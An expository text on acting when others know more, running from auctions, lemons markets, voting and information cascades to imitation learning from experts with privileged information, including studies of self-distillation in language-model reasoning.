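John Kagel and Dan Levin used errors of this kind in a 1986 experiment that Thaler describes. Groups of three to five bidders made about 65 per cent of the profit that rational bidding would have earned. Groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction, while rational bidders would have gained $4.68. The subjects bid more aggressively in the larger groups, when they should have bid more cautiously. In a related experiment, managers of construction firms did no better than students, although their firms regularly bid for contracts. The experimenters suggest that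 the managers avoid the winner's curse at work by using rules of thumb that they could not apply in the laboratory.

The winner's curse can occur even when bidders underestimate an item's value on average. In *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects to MBA students. According to Thaler, each jar was worth $8 and the average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

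### When knowledge prevents trade

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof applied similar reasoning to a whole market. Suppose used cars are worth between 0 and 100 to their owners, with all values equally common, and 50 per cent more to buyers. At any price p, owners offer only the cars worth p or less to them. These are worth 0.75p to buyers on average, so nobody buys. Wheeler points out two ways to restore such a market. Dealers can give buyers the missing information by certifying their cars and backing the claim with a warranty. Or the dealers could become as ignorant as the buyers, and both sides would then gain from trading at any price between 50 and 75.

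Sellers can therefore lose by being known to have information. Wheeler gives an example from Martin Osborne in which two players face two equally likely states. Player 1 has a safe act that pays her 1, and a risky act that pays her 2 if player 2 cooperates and nothing otherwise. If she takes the risk, player 2 can cooperate and get 2, or choose one of two other acts that each pay him 3 in one state and nothing in the other.

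If neither player knows the state, those other acts are worth only 1.5 on average to player 2, so he cooperates. Player 1 can rely on this, and both get 2. If player 2 learns the state and player 1 knows that he has, she expects him to take the 3, so she chooses her safe act, which leaves him with at most 1.5. Game Theory 101, an online course, explains that ignorance can make a promise of cooperation credible. Player 2 would be better off refusing the information, provided player 1 could see that he had refused it.

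In these examples, trade or cooperation could have benefited both sides. In 1982, Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey considered people whose only reason to trade is that they have received different information. They assumed that the traders started with the same prior probabilities, that none liked risk for its own sake, and that they had already made every trade that could benefit them all. Under these assumptions they proved the no-trade theorem, which is that new private information cannot lead to a trade that everyone expects to gain from, if it is common knowledge that everyone accepts the trade.

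Suppose two people each receive a banknote worth between 1 and 10 dollars, drawn at random, and see only their own. They can swap if both agree. Someone with a 10 never agrees to swap. Someone with a 9 can therefore receive at most a 9, so she has nothing to gain from swapping. The same argument applies to someone with an 8, and so on down to 1. People with low notes would expect to gain from swapping with a random partner, but not with a partner who wants to swap.

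Real markets have much more trading than the theorem might suggest. Some people sell because they need cash or want to reduce a risk, and others may disagree about the probabilities from the start. The theorem does not cover these trades. In practice, a less-informed trader can use it as a reminder to ask which of these reasons the other side has for trading. If she can't think of one, the other side may know more than she does.

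### Bidding against a better-informed rival

A cautious agent can sometimes still deal with people who know more. Hendricks and Porter (1988), in *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information*, examined US government auctions from 1959 to 1969 of drilling rights for offshore tracts next to ones where a company had already found oil or gas. This neighbour knew from its own drilling what the adjacent tract was likely to contain, while outsiders had only seismic surveys and whatever production they could observe.

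Hendricks and Porter compared these tracts with others sold between 1954 and 1969 in areas where nobody had drilled. The values below are averages per tract in millions of 1972 dollars.

| | Undrilled area | Next to a discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tracts | 1,056 | 144 |
| Value after drilling costs | 5.27 | 13.51 |
| Winning bid | 2.67 | 5.76 |
| Winner's net profit | 1.22 | 4.63 |
| Number of bidders | 3.46 | 2.73 |

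The tracts next to discoveries were worth far more but attracted fewer bidders. Neighbours captured about 44 per cent of the tracts' value, while outsiders roughly broke even. Outsiders lost money on the tracts that no neighbour bid for and made money on those where a neighbour did bid, as we would expect if the neighbours knew more.

Even so, Hendricks and Porter explain why rational outsiders won't always stay away. If they did, the neighbour would offer only the minimum price, and an outsider could profit by offering slightly more. But she can't bid predictably either, because the neighbour would then outbid her whenever the tract was worth more than her bid and let her win only when it was worth less.

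Suppose the neighbour knows a tract's value, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and there is no minimum price. In Hendricks and Porter's model, the neighbour bids half the value, and the highest outside bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50. An outsider who bids 30 beats the neighbour only when the tract is worth less than 60. Such tracts are worth 30 on average, so she breaks even, as she would with any other bid up to 50. The neighbour's average profit is a third of the average tract value.

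The company buyer did worse than this because the owners saw her offer before deciding whether to accept it. The neighbour has to bid without seeing the outsiders' bids, so it sometimes bids too little and loses a good tract. One or more outsiders bid in 69 per cent of the auctions in the data. The model assumes a single neighbour, but about two thirds of these tracts had several. Hendricks and Porter find signs that the neighbours coordinated their bids, which would explain why competition among them did not remove their profits.

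### Voting with someone who knows

A person can have reason to hold back when someone else knows more, even if both want the same thing. Suppose two voters want the better of two options, A and B, to win. Each option is equally likely to be better, and a coin toss breaks ties. One voter knows which is better, and the other has a private signal that is right with probability 0.6.

In a two-person vote between two options, an expert always picks the better one, a less-informed voter picks it 60% of the time, and a coin flip breaks ties. If both vote, the better option wins with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the less-informed voter abstains, it always wins. Her vote affects the result only when she disagrees with the expert, and then she is wrong. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer called this the swing voter's curse in 1996.

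Abstaining is not always the best way to let the expert decide. Suppose there is also a partisan who votes for A whichever option is better. The table shows how often the better option wins.

| The less-informed voter | No partisan | One partisan for A |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains | 100% | 75% |
| Follows her own signal | 80% | 80% |
| Always votes for B | 75% | 100% |

When a partisan votes for A, a voter who knows less than the expert should vote for B, even if her own signal favours A. Her vote cancels the partisan's and leaves the expert to decide.

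She should also vote if there are two equally reliable but fallible experts. If each is right with probability 0.7 and their errors are independent of each other's and of hers, the better option wins 70 per cent of the time without her and 74.2 per cent with her. Her vote now matters only when the experts disagree, and their disagreement gives her no reason to distrust her own signal.

Marco Battaglini, Rebecca Morton and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory in a laboratory in 2010. Some voters learned the state and others did not, and the experimenters varied the number of partisans and the prior probabilities. Uninformed voters tended to abstain when there were no partisans and to vote against the partisans' side when there were some. They did not fully offset the partisans' votes, and individuals behaved differently, but turnout and the quality of decisions were close to the theory's predictions.

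These subjects did much better than the company buyers. Those who abstained may have been following a familiar habit of leaving decisions to people who know more, without reasoning about when a vote matters. It is harder to explain the votes against partisans this way, because those votes required uninformed people to take a side.

### When one optimist is enough

In some groups, any member can act for everyone. For example, five scientists may each be able to publish a finding that could be dangerous. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg discussed such cases in 2016 under the name of the unilateralist's curse. Suppose publication is actually worth −1 to everyone, and each scientist's estimate of its value has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. A single scientist will think publication is worthwhile about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least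 one of the five does is

$$1 - 0.841^5 \approx 0.58$$

Suppose five scientists with the same aims can each publish a finding without the others' agreement. Even if their estimates of the value of publishing are right on average, the most optimistic scientist decides for the group, and that scientist's estimate is likely to be too high, as the winning bid in an auction often is. A scientist who is about to publish should therefore consider why nobody else has.

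Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should give weight to what the others think instead of acting on their own judgement alone. If the scientists took a majority vote, they would publish about 3 per cent of the time. If they can't consult each other, each could act only on an estimate above about 0.83, instead of above zero, and the group would then publish as rarely as a single scientist would. The higher minimum would rarely prevent publication when it is a good idea. If publication were worth +1, at least one scientist's estimate would still exceed the minimum 98 per cent of the time.

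The least-informed member of a group has the most reason to hold back. Suppose the standard deviation of the error is 0.5 for four of the scientists and 2 for the fifth. Each of the four will wrongly judge the harmful publication to be beneficial about 2 per cent of the time, and the fifth will do so about 31 per cent of the time.

The argument reverses if every member has a veto. An act worth +1 would then go ahead only if all five scientists approved, which would happen 42 per cent of the time with the original errors. A member who is about to block the act should wonder why the others have not blocked it.

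### Following other people's choices

An agent may see what other people chose without knowing why. In separate papers published in 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and the team of Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how copying can then lead a whole crowd into the same mistake.

Suppose people choose in turn between two restaurants. Each person has a private signal about which is better, which is right with probability 0.6, and can see all the earlier choices. The first person follows her signal. The second follows his if it agrees with her choice and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If both choose the same restaurant, the third should join them whatever her own signal, because their choices together are stronger evidence than her signal. Her choice then reveals nothing about her signal, so everyone after her is in the same position and should also join them, which is called an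 information cascade.

A long line of people will choose the better restaurant about 63 per cent of the time, barely more often than someone relying on her own signal. If 101 of them pooled their signals and followed the majority, they would choose correctly about 98 per cent of the time. Each person who copies the others is right to do so, but a hundred identical choices may contain no more evidence than the first two. Anyone whose own signal is right more than 63 per cent of the time should therefore trust it over the crowd.

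Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, found that copying others can help even when their choices add no evidence. In their experiment, an urn contained six balls of one colour and four of another. Groups of eight people guessed the majority colour in each of 20 rounds, and each person drew a ball after every guess. Some groups saw all the draws so far, while others also saw everyone's previous guesses.

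A perfect reasoner would learn nothing from the guesses, since she could count the balls herself. But the people who saw them were correct about 5 per cent more often. The benefit was largest when the two colours had come up almost equally often. In those rounds, people chose the more frequent colour 79 per cent of the time if they saw the guesses and 73 per cent if they did not. Agranov and colleagues suggest that many people misread a close count, and that others' guesses helped to correct their mistakes. All the sessions without visible guesses took place online, while half of those with visible guesses took place in a laboratory. However, the online and laboratory results for visible guesses were very similar.

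People who saw their own draws and the others' guesses did better than people who saw only their own draws, but copying had limits, since groups of eight did no better than groups of four. When all draws and guesses were public, the larger groups were correct about 10 per cent more often than the smaller ones. Agranov and colleagues also cite a 2010 review by Georg Weizsäcker, which found that people in cascade experiments rely on their own signals more than is good for them. This may help the people who choose later, because it makes the earlier choices more informative.

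In *Informative Imitation*, Antić and Pei (2026) use a theoretical model to show that copying can also make a crowd's behaviour better evidence. People choose in turn between a safe act and a risky one, which may be good or bad. Some know which it is, and some have such low costs that they take the risky act anyway. Each person sees only the last few choices, so she cannot tell how long a run of risky choices has lasted.

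Suppose half the people are informed, half of both the informed and the uninformed have low costs, and everyone sees the last two choices. If uninformed people with high costs never copy, two risky choices are 2.25 times as likely when the risky act is good as when it is bad. If they always copy two risky choices, the ratio rises to 2.5. Copying makes runs of risky choices longer, so the two choices a person sees are more likely to come from a long run. A long run is good evidence because it probably includes several informed people, who would have broken it if the act were bad.

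An uninformed person who needs a ratio of 2.4 should therefore copy only if others like her do. Antić and Pei prove that when both patterns are stable, nobody is worse off in the one with more copying. The effect can reverse if people discover the risky act only by seeing someone else take it or by learning whether it is good. When few people are informed and most would take the act whatever its quality, copying makes more of those people aware of it, so a run is weaker evidence.

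### Reluctance to bet when others know more

People sometimes become more cautious merely because they are reminded that others know more. In 1995, Craig Fox and Amos Tversky asked students what they would pay for a bet that paid $100 if they guessed the colour of a chip drawn from a bag. One bag held equal numbers of red and black chips, and the other held an unknown mixture. Students who priced both bets offered about $24 for the known mixture and $15 for the unknown one. Students who priced only one bet offered about $18, whichever bet it was.

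Fox and Tversky called their explanation the comparative ignorance hypothesis. They argued that people avoid an ambiguous bet when they feel less competent after comparing it with a bet they understand better, or comparing themselves with a better-informed person. In another experiment, psychology students were less willing to bet on a company's share price if the experimenters mentioned that economics graduate students and professional stock analysts were answering the same questions.

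Later experiments support a weaker version of the hypothesis. Clare Chow and Rakesh Sarin found in 2001 that people valued bets on known mixtures more than bets on unknown ones even when they judged each bet separately, though the gap was smaller. In 2002, they reported that people would rather bet on something nobody could know than on something that someone else knew but they did not. Rules for ambiguity that depend only on the agent's own set of probabilities do not predict this preference, since her probabilities can be the same in both cases.

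Deborah Frisch and Jonathan Baron argued in 1988 that people avoid ambiguity because they notice that relevant information is missing. This reluctance is often reasonable, since they may be able to get the information by waiting, or an opponent may already have it. Neither reason applies to a fair draw with no opponent, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein argued that people who hold back there are misapplying a habit. The habit also doesn't reliably protect people when they need it. Samuelson and Bazerman's subjects read that the owners would know the company's value, and most still offered too much.

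Whether the reluctance is sensible depends on what the better-informed person can do. Suppose an agent offers a bet on an event she thinks has an even chance. She wins 15 if the event happens and loses 10 if it doesn't, so the bet is worth 2.5 if the other side always accepts. Someone who knows the outcome will accept only when she is going to lose, which makes the offer worth −5. If she thinks the other side knows the outcome with probability q, and will always accept if they don't know it, her offer is worth 2.5 − 7.5q. She should withhold it if q is more than one third. Stock analysts who only answer the same questionnaire cannot accept or refuse her bet, so their knowledge does not change its value.

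## Why copying an expert's behaviour can fail

People who know less than an expert often try to copy the expert. Suppose Jill sees an expert who knows which drug is the cure prescribe B for Jill's patient. If the expert shares her aims, she can infer that B is the cure and should prescribe it too. An expert with the 99 per cent test would also be worth copying, because his choice of B would make her 99 per cent sure, which is above her threshold of 98.2 per cent. The person she copies must have evidence of his own, and someone in an information cascade may not have any.

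Now suppose that Jill has only the expert's records of past patients, half of whom received B and half C. She can learn from them what the expert knows about patients in general, such as the correct dose of each drug, but not what the expert would have known about her own patient. If she copies the expert by giving B half the time and C half the time, her expected utility is −450, even though every prescription in the records was a cure.

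The same problem arises in imitation learning, a machine learning method in which a program learns to reproduce an expert's choices from examples. The expert often has privileged information, which the program will not have when it acts. For instance, a robot that navigates by camera may learn from a route planner that has a full map. The imitation gap is the mismatch or loss that results from copying a policy that relies on such information.

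### The perfect imitator plays an average

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove a short result about what an ideal imitator learns. Let s be the state, which the expert sees, and o the part of it that the learner sees. If the learner can represent any policy that depends only on o, and training succeeds completely, it ends up with

$$\pi_{\text{copy}}(a \mid o) = E\big[\pi_{\text{expert}}(a \mid s)\,\big|\,o\big]$$

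A learner that copies the expert takes each act as often as the expert does on average over all the states that look the same to the learner.

The proof follows from how such programs usually learn. Training penalises the learner by −log π(a | o) whenever the expert takes act a, so an act to which the learner gave a low probability costs it a lot. Let m(a) be the expert's average probability of taking act a when the learner sees o. The learner's average penalty is then

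$$-\sum_a m(a)\log \pi(a \mid o) = H(m) + R(m\,\|\,\pi)$$

H(m) is the entropy of m, which the learner cannot change. R is the relative entropy from the multiplier rule, which is zero only if π equals m. The penalty is therefore lowest when the learner plays the average, m.

If Jill trained herself in this way, she would give B half the time and C half the time. She would never give A, because the expert doesn't give it in any state. Her better policies also get higher penalties. Guessing between B and C has an average penalty of 0.69 and an expected utility of −450. Giving A nine times in ten and guessing otherwise has a penalty of 3.0 and an expected utility of 27. Always giving A is her best policy, but its penalty is infinite.

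Weihs and colleagues illustrate the result with a game called Poisoned Doors. In the four-door version, the first door pays 1 but opens only with a long code, which is the same in every game. The other three open freely. One of them, chosen at random for each game, pays 2, and the other two pay −2. An expert who knows which door pays 2 opens it at once. The imitator doesn't know which door that is, so it learns to open one of the three free doors at random, for an average payoff of (2 − 2 − 2)/3 = −2/3.

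A player who does not know where the 2 is should open the first door. A free door would be better only if its chance of having the 2 were above three quarters, and that chance is one third. The code never changes, so the imitator could have learned it from an expert who used it, but this expert never has a reason to use it.

Choosing the expert's most common act instead of the average would not help the imitator. The three free doors are equally common in the expert's games, as B and C are in the doctor's records, so the imitator would still be guessing.

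### An act the expert never shows

In Poisoned Doors, the safe act ends the game. In the tiger problem, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra published in 1998, the learner needs to gather information first. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a reward is behind the other, with both arrangements equally likely. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, and opening the other gains 10. The learner can also listen, which loses 1 point each time, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85 per cent of the time.

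*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this problem to show how imitation fails. The expert knows where the tiger is, so it always opens the other door and gains 10. The imitator sees each door opened half the time and opens one at random, for an average of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45.

Listening once is not enough to make opening a door worthwhile. After one sound, opening the door on the quiet side is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two sounds from the same side, the chance that the tiger is there rises to

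$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.97$$

and opening the other door is worth about 6.7. As with Jill's tests, evidence that would not justify acting can do so in combination.

Sounds that disagree cancel out, so the agent can wait until one side leads by a chosen number of sounds. The table assumes that the agent opens only one door and values later payoffs as much as earlier ones.

| Lead required before opening | Chance of avoiding the tiger | Average number of sounds | Expected total |
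|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 5.7 | 4.2 |

The best of these policies listens until it has a lead of three and earns about half of what the expert does. The expert never listens, because it would lose 1 and learn nothing. An imitator that plays the average of the expert's behaviour therefore never listens either.

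### More demonstrations and on-the-spot corrections

More demonstrations let the imitator estimate the expert's average behaviour more accurately. After ten games of the tiger problem, it might have seen the left door opened seven times; after a million, its estimate of that proportion will be very close to a half. But it still has no information about which door hides the tiger in the next game, and it has never seen the expert listen.

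A more promising remedy is to have the expert correct the learner while it practises. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced the standard method, DAgger, in 2011. The learner acts, the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would take, and the learner trains on the growing collection of labels. This addresses a different weakness of copying, which is that a small mistake may lead the learner into a situation that never came up in the demonstrations, where it may make a larger mistake and drift further from anything it has seen.

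In the tiger problem, the expert's correction is always to open the door without the tiger. If the learner happens to have heard two sounds from the left, the expert says "open the right door" 97 per cent of the time, so the learner can learn how to use sounds. But the expert never says "listen". The corrections would be enough if the expert were also present when the learner chose for real, but then the learner would be following advice, which is a different way of using an expert.

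Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, measured how far corrections help in three tasks. In Corners, an agent starts in the middle of a grid and must reach one of the four corners, but only the teacher sees which one. In TunnelVision, an agent must cross a grid full of obstacles. The teacher sees all the neighbouring squares, so it never has to turn, but the student sees only the three in front of it and must turn to see the others. CollectHealth is a three-dimensional navigation task in which the teacher also has extra information. The teachers succeeded every time in all three tasks. The table gives the students' success rates.

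| | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded choices | 24% | 12% | 28% |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% |
| Learning from rewards, without a teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% |

DAgger made a large difference in CollectHealth but very little in TunnelVision, where the student has to look around in ways the teacher never does. A student could learn both grid tasks perfectly by trial and error, so it did better without a teacher than with one. Mammadov and colleagues repeated the experiments with students that could see what the teachers saw. Every method then matched or nearly matched the teacher, which is good evidence that the missing information had caused the failures.

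### Mistaking an effect for a cause

An imitator can also fail when it sees everything the expert sees. In 2019, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described a program that learns to drive from camera images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The program can predict the braking from the light, so it doesn't have to learn to detect pedestrians. When it drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so nothing prompts it to brake. De Haan and his co-authors called this causal confusion, and showed that giving a learner more information can make it perform worse. Their remedy was to have the program test different guesses about what causes the expert's behaviour, using rewards or the expert's answers to find the right one.

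A related confusion arises when the learner remembers its own actions. In a version of an example that Weihs and colleagues use, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor of 21 squares, with a goal at one end, and can see only one square ahead. The expert knows where the goal is and walks straight to it in 10 steps. A sensible agent without this knowledge would walk towards one end and turn back if the goal was not there, which takes 19 steps on average.

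In the demonstrations, whenever the expert steps right, it keeps going right and finds the goal. A learner that remembers its past steps therefore learns to keep going in whatever direction it started. It picks its first step at random, but then treats that step as evidence of where the goal is, as if the expert had chosen it. Half the time it arrives at the wrong end, and the demonstrations don't show what to do there.

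In 2021, Pedro Ortega and colleagues analysed the mistakes a learner makes when it treats its own actions as evidence about the hidden state, and called them delusions. In the demonstrations, the expert steps right only when the goal is on the right, so after seeing that step the learner can put the probability that the goal is there at 1. If the learner chooses the step itself, the probability is still a half. The learner needs to treat only the expert's actions as evidence about the hidden state.

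On-the-spot corrections fix this mistake. When the learner steps right at random during training, the expert tells it to go left half the time, so it learns that its own steps are not evidence. But it then goes back to averaging the expert's actions. Weihs and colleagues show that an imitator trained on situations from all over the corridor moves left or right with equal probability until it can see one of the ends. In a corridor of 21 squares, this random walk takes an average of 81 steps to come within sight of an end, and another 10 to reach the goal. The imitator always gets there eventually, but takes nearly five times as long as the sensible agent.

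Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version of this problem. They trained students with a limited range of vision to copy teachers whose policies were best for the same range or a longer one. Students did nearly as well as possible when the ranges were equal, but much worse when the teacher could see even slightly further. The size of this gap did not by itself determine how badly students did, since the teachers with the longest range did not always produce the worst students.

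### When copying works

Suppose the patient's blood type determines which drug cures them, as Mason imagined. If the expert's records include blood types and Jill can find out her own patient's, she can learn the expert's policy from the records and follow it perfectly without knowing why it works.

When the learner can only guess at the hidden state, the loss depends on how well it can guess. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, give a bound for a task with H steps, in which the total reward is between 0 and 1. Let ε_h be the average chance that the learner's best guess about the state is wrong at step h. An ideal imitator then falls short of the expert by at most

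$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\varepsilon_h$$

The factor of 2 comes from policy averaging. Following the averaged policy is equivalent to drawing a state at random from the learner's beliefs and doing what the expert would do in that state. If the most likely state has probability 1 − ε, then the drawn state and the actual state are both that state with probability at least (1 − ε)², which is at least 1 − 2ε. So at each step, the learner acts as the expert would in the actual state, except with probability at most 2ε.

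If the learner's guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong at each of 100 steps, the learner loses at most 0.2. In the tiger problem, the guess has an even chance of being wrong before the learner hears any sound, so the bound rises to 1 and guarantees nothing. But a learner that cannot identify the state may still do well, because it doesn't need to distinguish states in which the expert would act the same way. Song and colleagues prove a version of the bound that depends only on uncertainty about what the expert would do.

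Randomness in the environment also affects how well copying works. Suppose each observation identifies the state except with some small probability δ. If the state changes predictably, the learner can combine many observations, and its early mistakes soon stop mattering. An ideal imitator's total loss is then of the order of δ, however long the task. If the state changes at random, old observations may be useless for identifying the present one, so the learner faces the same risk of error at every step. In the worst case, the mismatch between its behaviour and the expert's grows in proportion to the number of steps.

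Song and colleagues tested this with a simulated two-legged walker, dog and humanoid that had to run or walk. The experts knew the exact state of the body, but the learners had only a few recent observations. When the bodies moved predictably, DAgger gave the best results on all three and took less time than learning directly from rewards. Copying recorded behaviour without corrections was competitive only for the walker. With random noise added to the movements, imitation lost its advantage, and learning from rewards did better at the higher noise levels. A longer memory did not help the imitators, but it sometimes helped the learners that used rewards.

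In 2022, Gokul Swamy and colleagues studied learners that start without knowing the hidden facts but can infer them over time. For example, a driver may know that the road is icy, while the program copying him has to infer it from how the car handles. They showed that if the learner's history eventually reveals the facts, a learner that remembers this history and is corrected as it acts can match the expert in the long run. Without corrections, it may fall into the delusion Ortega and colleagues described.

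Driving normally reveals whether the road is icy, but opening a door in the tiger problem reveals the tiger's location only when it is too late to avoid the tiger. Vuorio and colleagues point out that the work of Swamy and of Ortega assumes the learner never needs to explore in ways the expert doesn't. Anyone considering copying an expert should therefore ask whether acting like the expert would reveal what the expert knows in time to avoid a serious mistake.

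### Language models and worked solutions

Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer a mathematical question. To improve this reasoning, researchers sometimes use self-distillation, in which the same model is both teacher and student. The teacher sees the problem and its solution, while the student sees only the problem and learns to write as the teacher would. The teacher is no more capable than the student, so its only advantage is privileged information, namely the solution.

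Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, examined how seeing a solution changes what a teacher model writes. They took 100 problems that a model with seven billion parameters usually got wrong and counted ten words that express uncertainty, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe". Without help, the model was right 30 per cent of the time and used 182.5 of these words per answer. With the full solution in view, it was right 98 per cent of the time and used 8.8. Shorter answers (1,873 tokens instead of 13,054) explain only part of this drop, because the uncertainty words also fell from about 14 per thousand tokens to about 5.

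Kim and colleagues then trained the model on 800 correct answers of one kind or the other. The table shows its percentage scores on four sets of mathematical problems.

| | Before training | Trained on unguided answers | Trained on answers written with the solution in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 54.8 | 51.0 | 20.2 |
| AIME25 | 37.9 | 40.0 | 12.7 |
| AMC23 | 89.1 | 87.7 | 57.0 |
| MATH500 | 92.2 | 90.9 | 65.5 |

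The guided and unguided answers were all correct. Training on the unguided ones made little difference, but training on the guided ones sharply lowered every score. The model had learned to write as if it had the solution.

Policy averaging explains how this can happen. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) proves a version of the result for language models. The ideal student gives each token the teacher's average probability over all the solutions the teacher might have been shown. It is therefore at least as uncertain about the next token as the teacher is on average. But if the teacher rarely checks its work, whichever solution it is shown, the student will rarely check its work either. Like the imitator in the tiger problem, the student has to guess more than the teacher did and has learned not to look for more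 evidence.

The guided answers were also about a sixth as long, so the comparison between the two sets of answers does not prove that the missing words caused the harm. Kim and colleagues therefore trained the model in the ordinary way, by rewarding correct answers, but penalised each uncertainty word. Its answers became shorter and less accurate, though the harm was smaller than with self-distillation. This is better evidence that discouraging expressions of doubt can damage reasoning, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of doubt from that of length, since the penalty reduced both.

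Self-distillation does not always have this effect. In chemistry, it shortened the answers and raised the scores. Kim and colleagues point out that the chemistry questions were of only six main types, which were the same in training and testing, whereas the mathematical training set had 14,000 different problems and the tests used others. To check whether this difference explained the results, they varied the number of mathematical problems in training. With 128 or fewer, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on those problems, with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it began to fall behind training by rewards. A student that repeatedly sees the same few kinds of problem can learn what the teacher knew about them, so it has less need to check.

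### Studies in which privileged teachers helped

Other studies from 2026 report gains in mathematics from teachers that see the solution. In most of them, the student writes its own answer and the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token at each point. The teacher therefore corrects the student's attempts, as in DAgger, instead of writing answers for it to copy. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews this work and reports that, in the study that introduced the method, it matched or beat training by rewards while the student wrote far less text in training. The score of a small model on AIME25 rose from 36.7 to 43.9.

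They also warn against relying on such scores. AIME has only thirty questions, so a gain of seven points is about two more correct answers, and two runs of the same model can differ by as much as fifteen points. The score of 43.9 was the highest at any stage of training, and the final score was 41.1. Robert and Qader add that later studies found losses of up to 17 per cent in models that reason at length.

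Hossain and colleagues found that this method helped larger models less. Averaged over three competitions, it raised scores by 3.05 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 1.98 points for one with 4 billion and 0.14 points for one with 8 billion. To find out where the teacher's information made a difference, they cut off the smallest model's attempts partway and let it continue with or without the solution. On attempts that had originally failed, it reached the correct answer 77 per cent of the time with the solution and 37 per cent without it. On attempts that had originally succeeded, it did so 99 per cent of the time with the solution and 95 per cent without it.

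The teacher's advantage was therefore greatest on the failed attempts, where it depended most on information that the student would never have. About 70 per cent of the training was on failed attempts. When Hossain and colleagues used almost only successful attempts, all three sizes of model gained between 3.2 and 3.8 points. They also replaced the written solution shown to the teacher with another of the student's own attempts, usually a failed one. This removed most of the privileged information, and the largest model did better as a result.

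Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, compared teachers that saw a solution with identical teachers that did not. In their main experiment, the teacher was set to reason at length and the student to answer directly, so the two differed even without a solution. A student with 1.7 billion parameters gained 1.8 points from a teacher with no solution, 1.7 from one that saw the answer to a different problem, and 3.1 from one with a polished solution. The polished solution's extra 1.3 points over no solution could be due to chance, given that Zhang and colleagues tested six kinds of information. In a second model, a full chain of reasoning added 2 points partway through training, but by the end the model was doing worse than before training.

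When the students also reasoned at length during training, both models lost performance instead of gaining it, even though the problems and solutions were the same. Kim and colleagues likewise found the largest losses in a model that reasons at length. The studies that report gains show that a teacher can help for reasons other than its privileged information, and that this information does least harm where the student could nearly have managed without it. These studies are therefore consistent with the averaging result.

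### Mixing imitation with rewards

One remedy is to copy the expert only where copying is possible. Weihs and colleagues call their method ADVISOR. It trains a second imitator alongside the main learner, with the single task of predicting the teacher's acts from what the learner can see. Where the predictions are good, the learner copies the teacher. Where they are poor, it learns from rewards by trial and error. If d measures how far the second imitator's prediction is from what the teacher does, copying gets a weight of

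$$w = e^{-\alpha d}$$

and learning from rewards gets a weight of 1 − w. The constant α sets how quickly the learner stops trusting the teacher.

When the teacher always takes a single act, w is q^α, where q is the probability that the second imitator assigned to that act. In the tiger problem with α = 4, q is a half before the first sound, so copying has a weight of only 0.06 and the learner can discover that listening helps. After two sounds from the same side, q is usually 0.97 and the weight is 0.88, so the learner can copy the teacher's choice of door.

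In Poisoned Doors, ADVISOR reached the best possible average of 1. Learning from rewards alone averaged 0, and the best method that used only imitation averaged −0.59. The best of the usual ways of combining the two averaged −0.17, which is worse than learning from rewards alone. A learner that copies first and learns from rewards afterwards has to stop opening doors that need no code and then find the code by chance. In a realistic simulation where a robot had to reach a given point in a building, ADVISOR succeeded 88 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for rewards alone and 77 per cent for imitation alone. When the robot had to find a kind of object instead, ADVISOR learned faster than the alternatives but finished slightly behind rewards alone, at 30 per cent against 32.

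### Copying the expert's aims

ADVISOR needs rewards during training, and often nobody can specify them. Vuorio and colleagues propose that the learner should infer the expert's goal from the demonstrations, and then find the best way to achieve it with the learner's own information. In the tiger problem, the learner would infer that the reward is good and the tiger is bad. It could then calculate that it should listen before opening a door.

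The demonstrations contain no evidence about the penalty for listening, so the learner needs a prior for it. Vuorio and colleagues express the value of listening as a multiple k of the highest reward, so the true penalty of 1 corresponds to k = −0.1. If the prior puts k at 1, the learner treats listening as being as good as finding the reward, and listens for ever. If the prior puts k too low, the learner opens a door too soon. In a larger version of the problem, set in a maze, a range of middle values of k led to sensible behaviour, while a learner without the prior began by choosing a door at random.

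An expert who never makes a mistake also gives no evidence of how bad the mistakes would be. Jill's expert would always prescribe the cure, whether the wrong drug was worth −1000 or 70. Jill therefore cannot learn from the expert's records whether to give drug A, as she should in the first case, or guess between B and C, as she should in the second. The learner in the tiger problem was in the same position, and Vuorio and colleagues had to supply the range from −100 to 10 themselves. An expert who sometimes made mistakes, but made fewer when the consequences were worse, would be more informative.

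The method also requires a simulator to practise in and a list of exploratory acts that are safe to try. The list is a demanding requirement, because it gives the learner much of the information that the expert's behaviour failed to show.

### Fitting the teacher to the student

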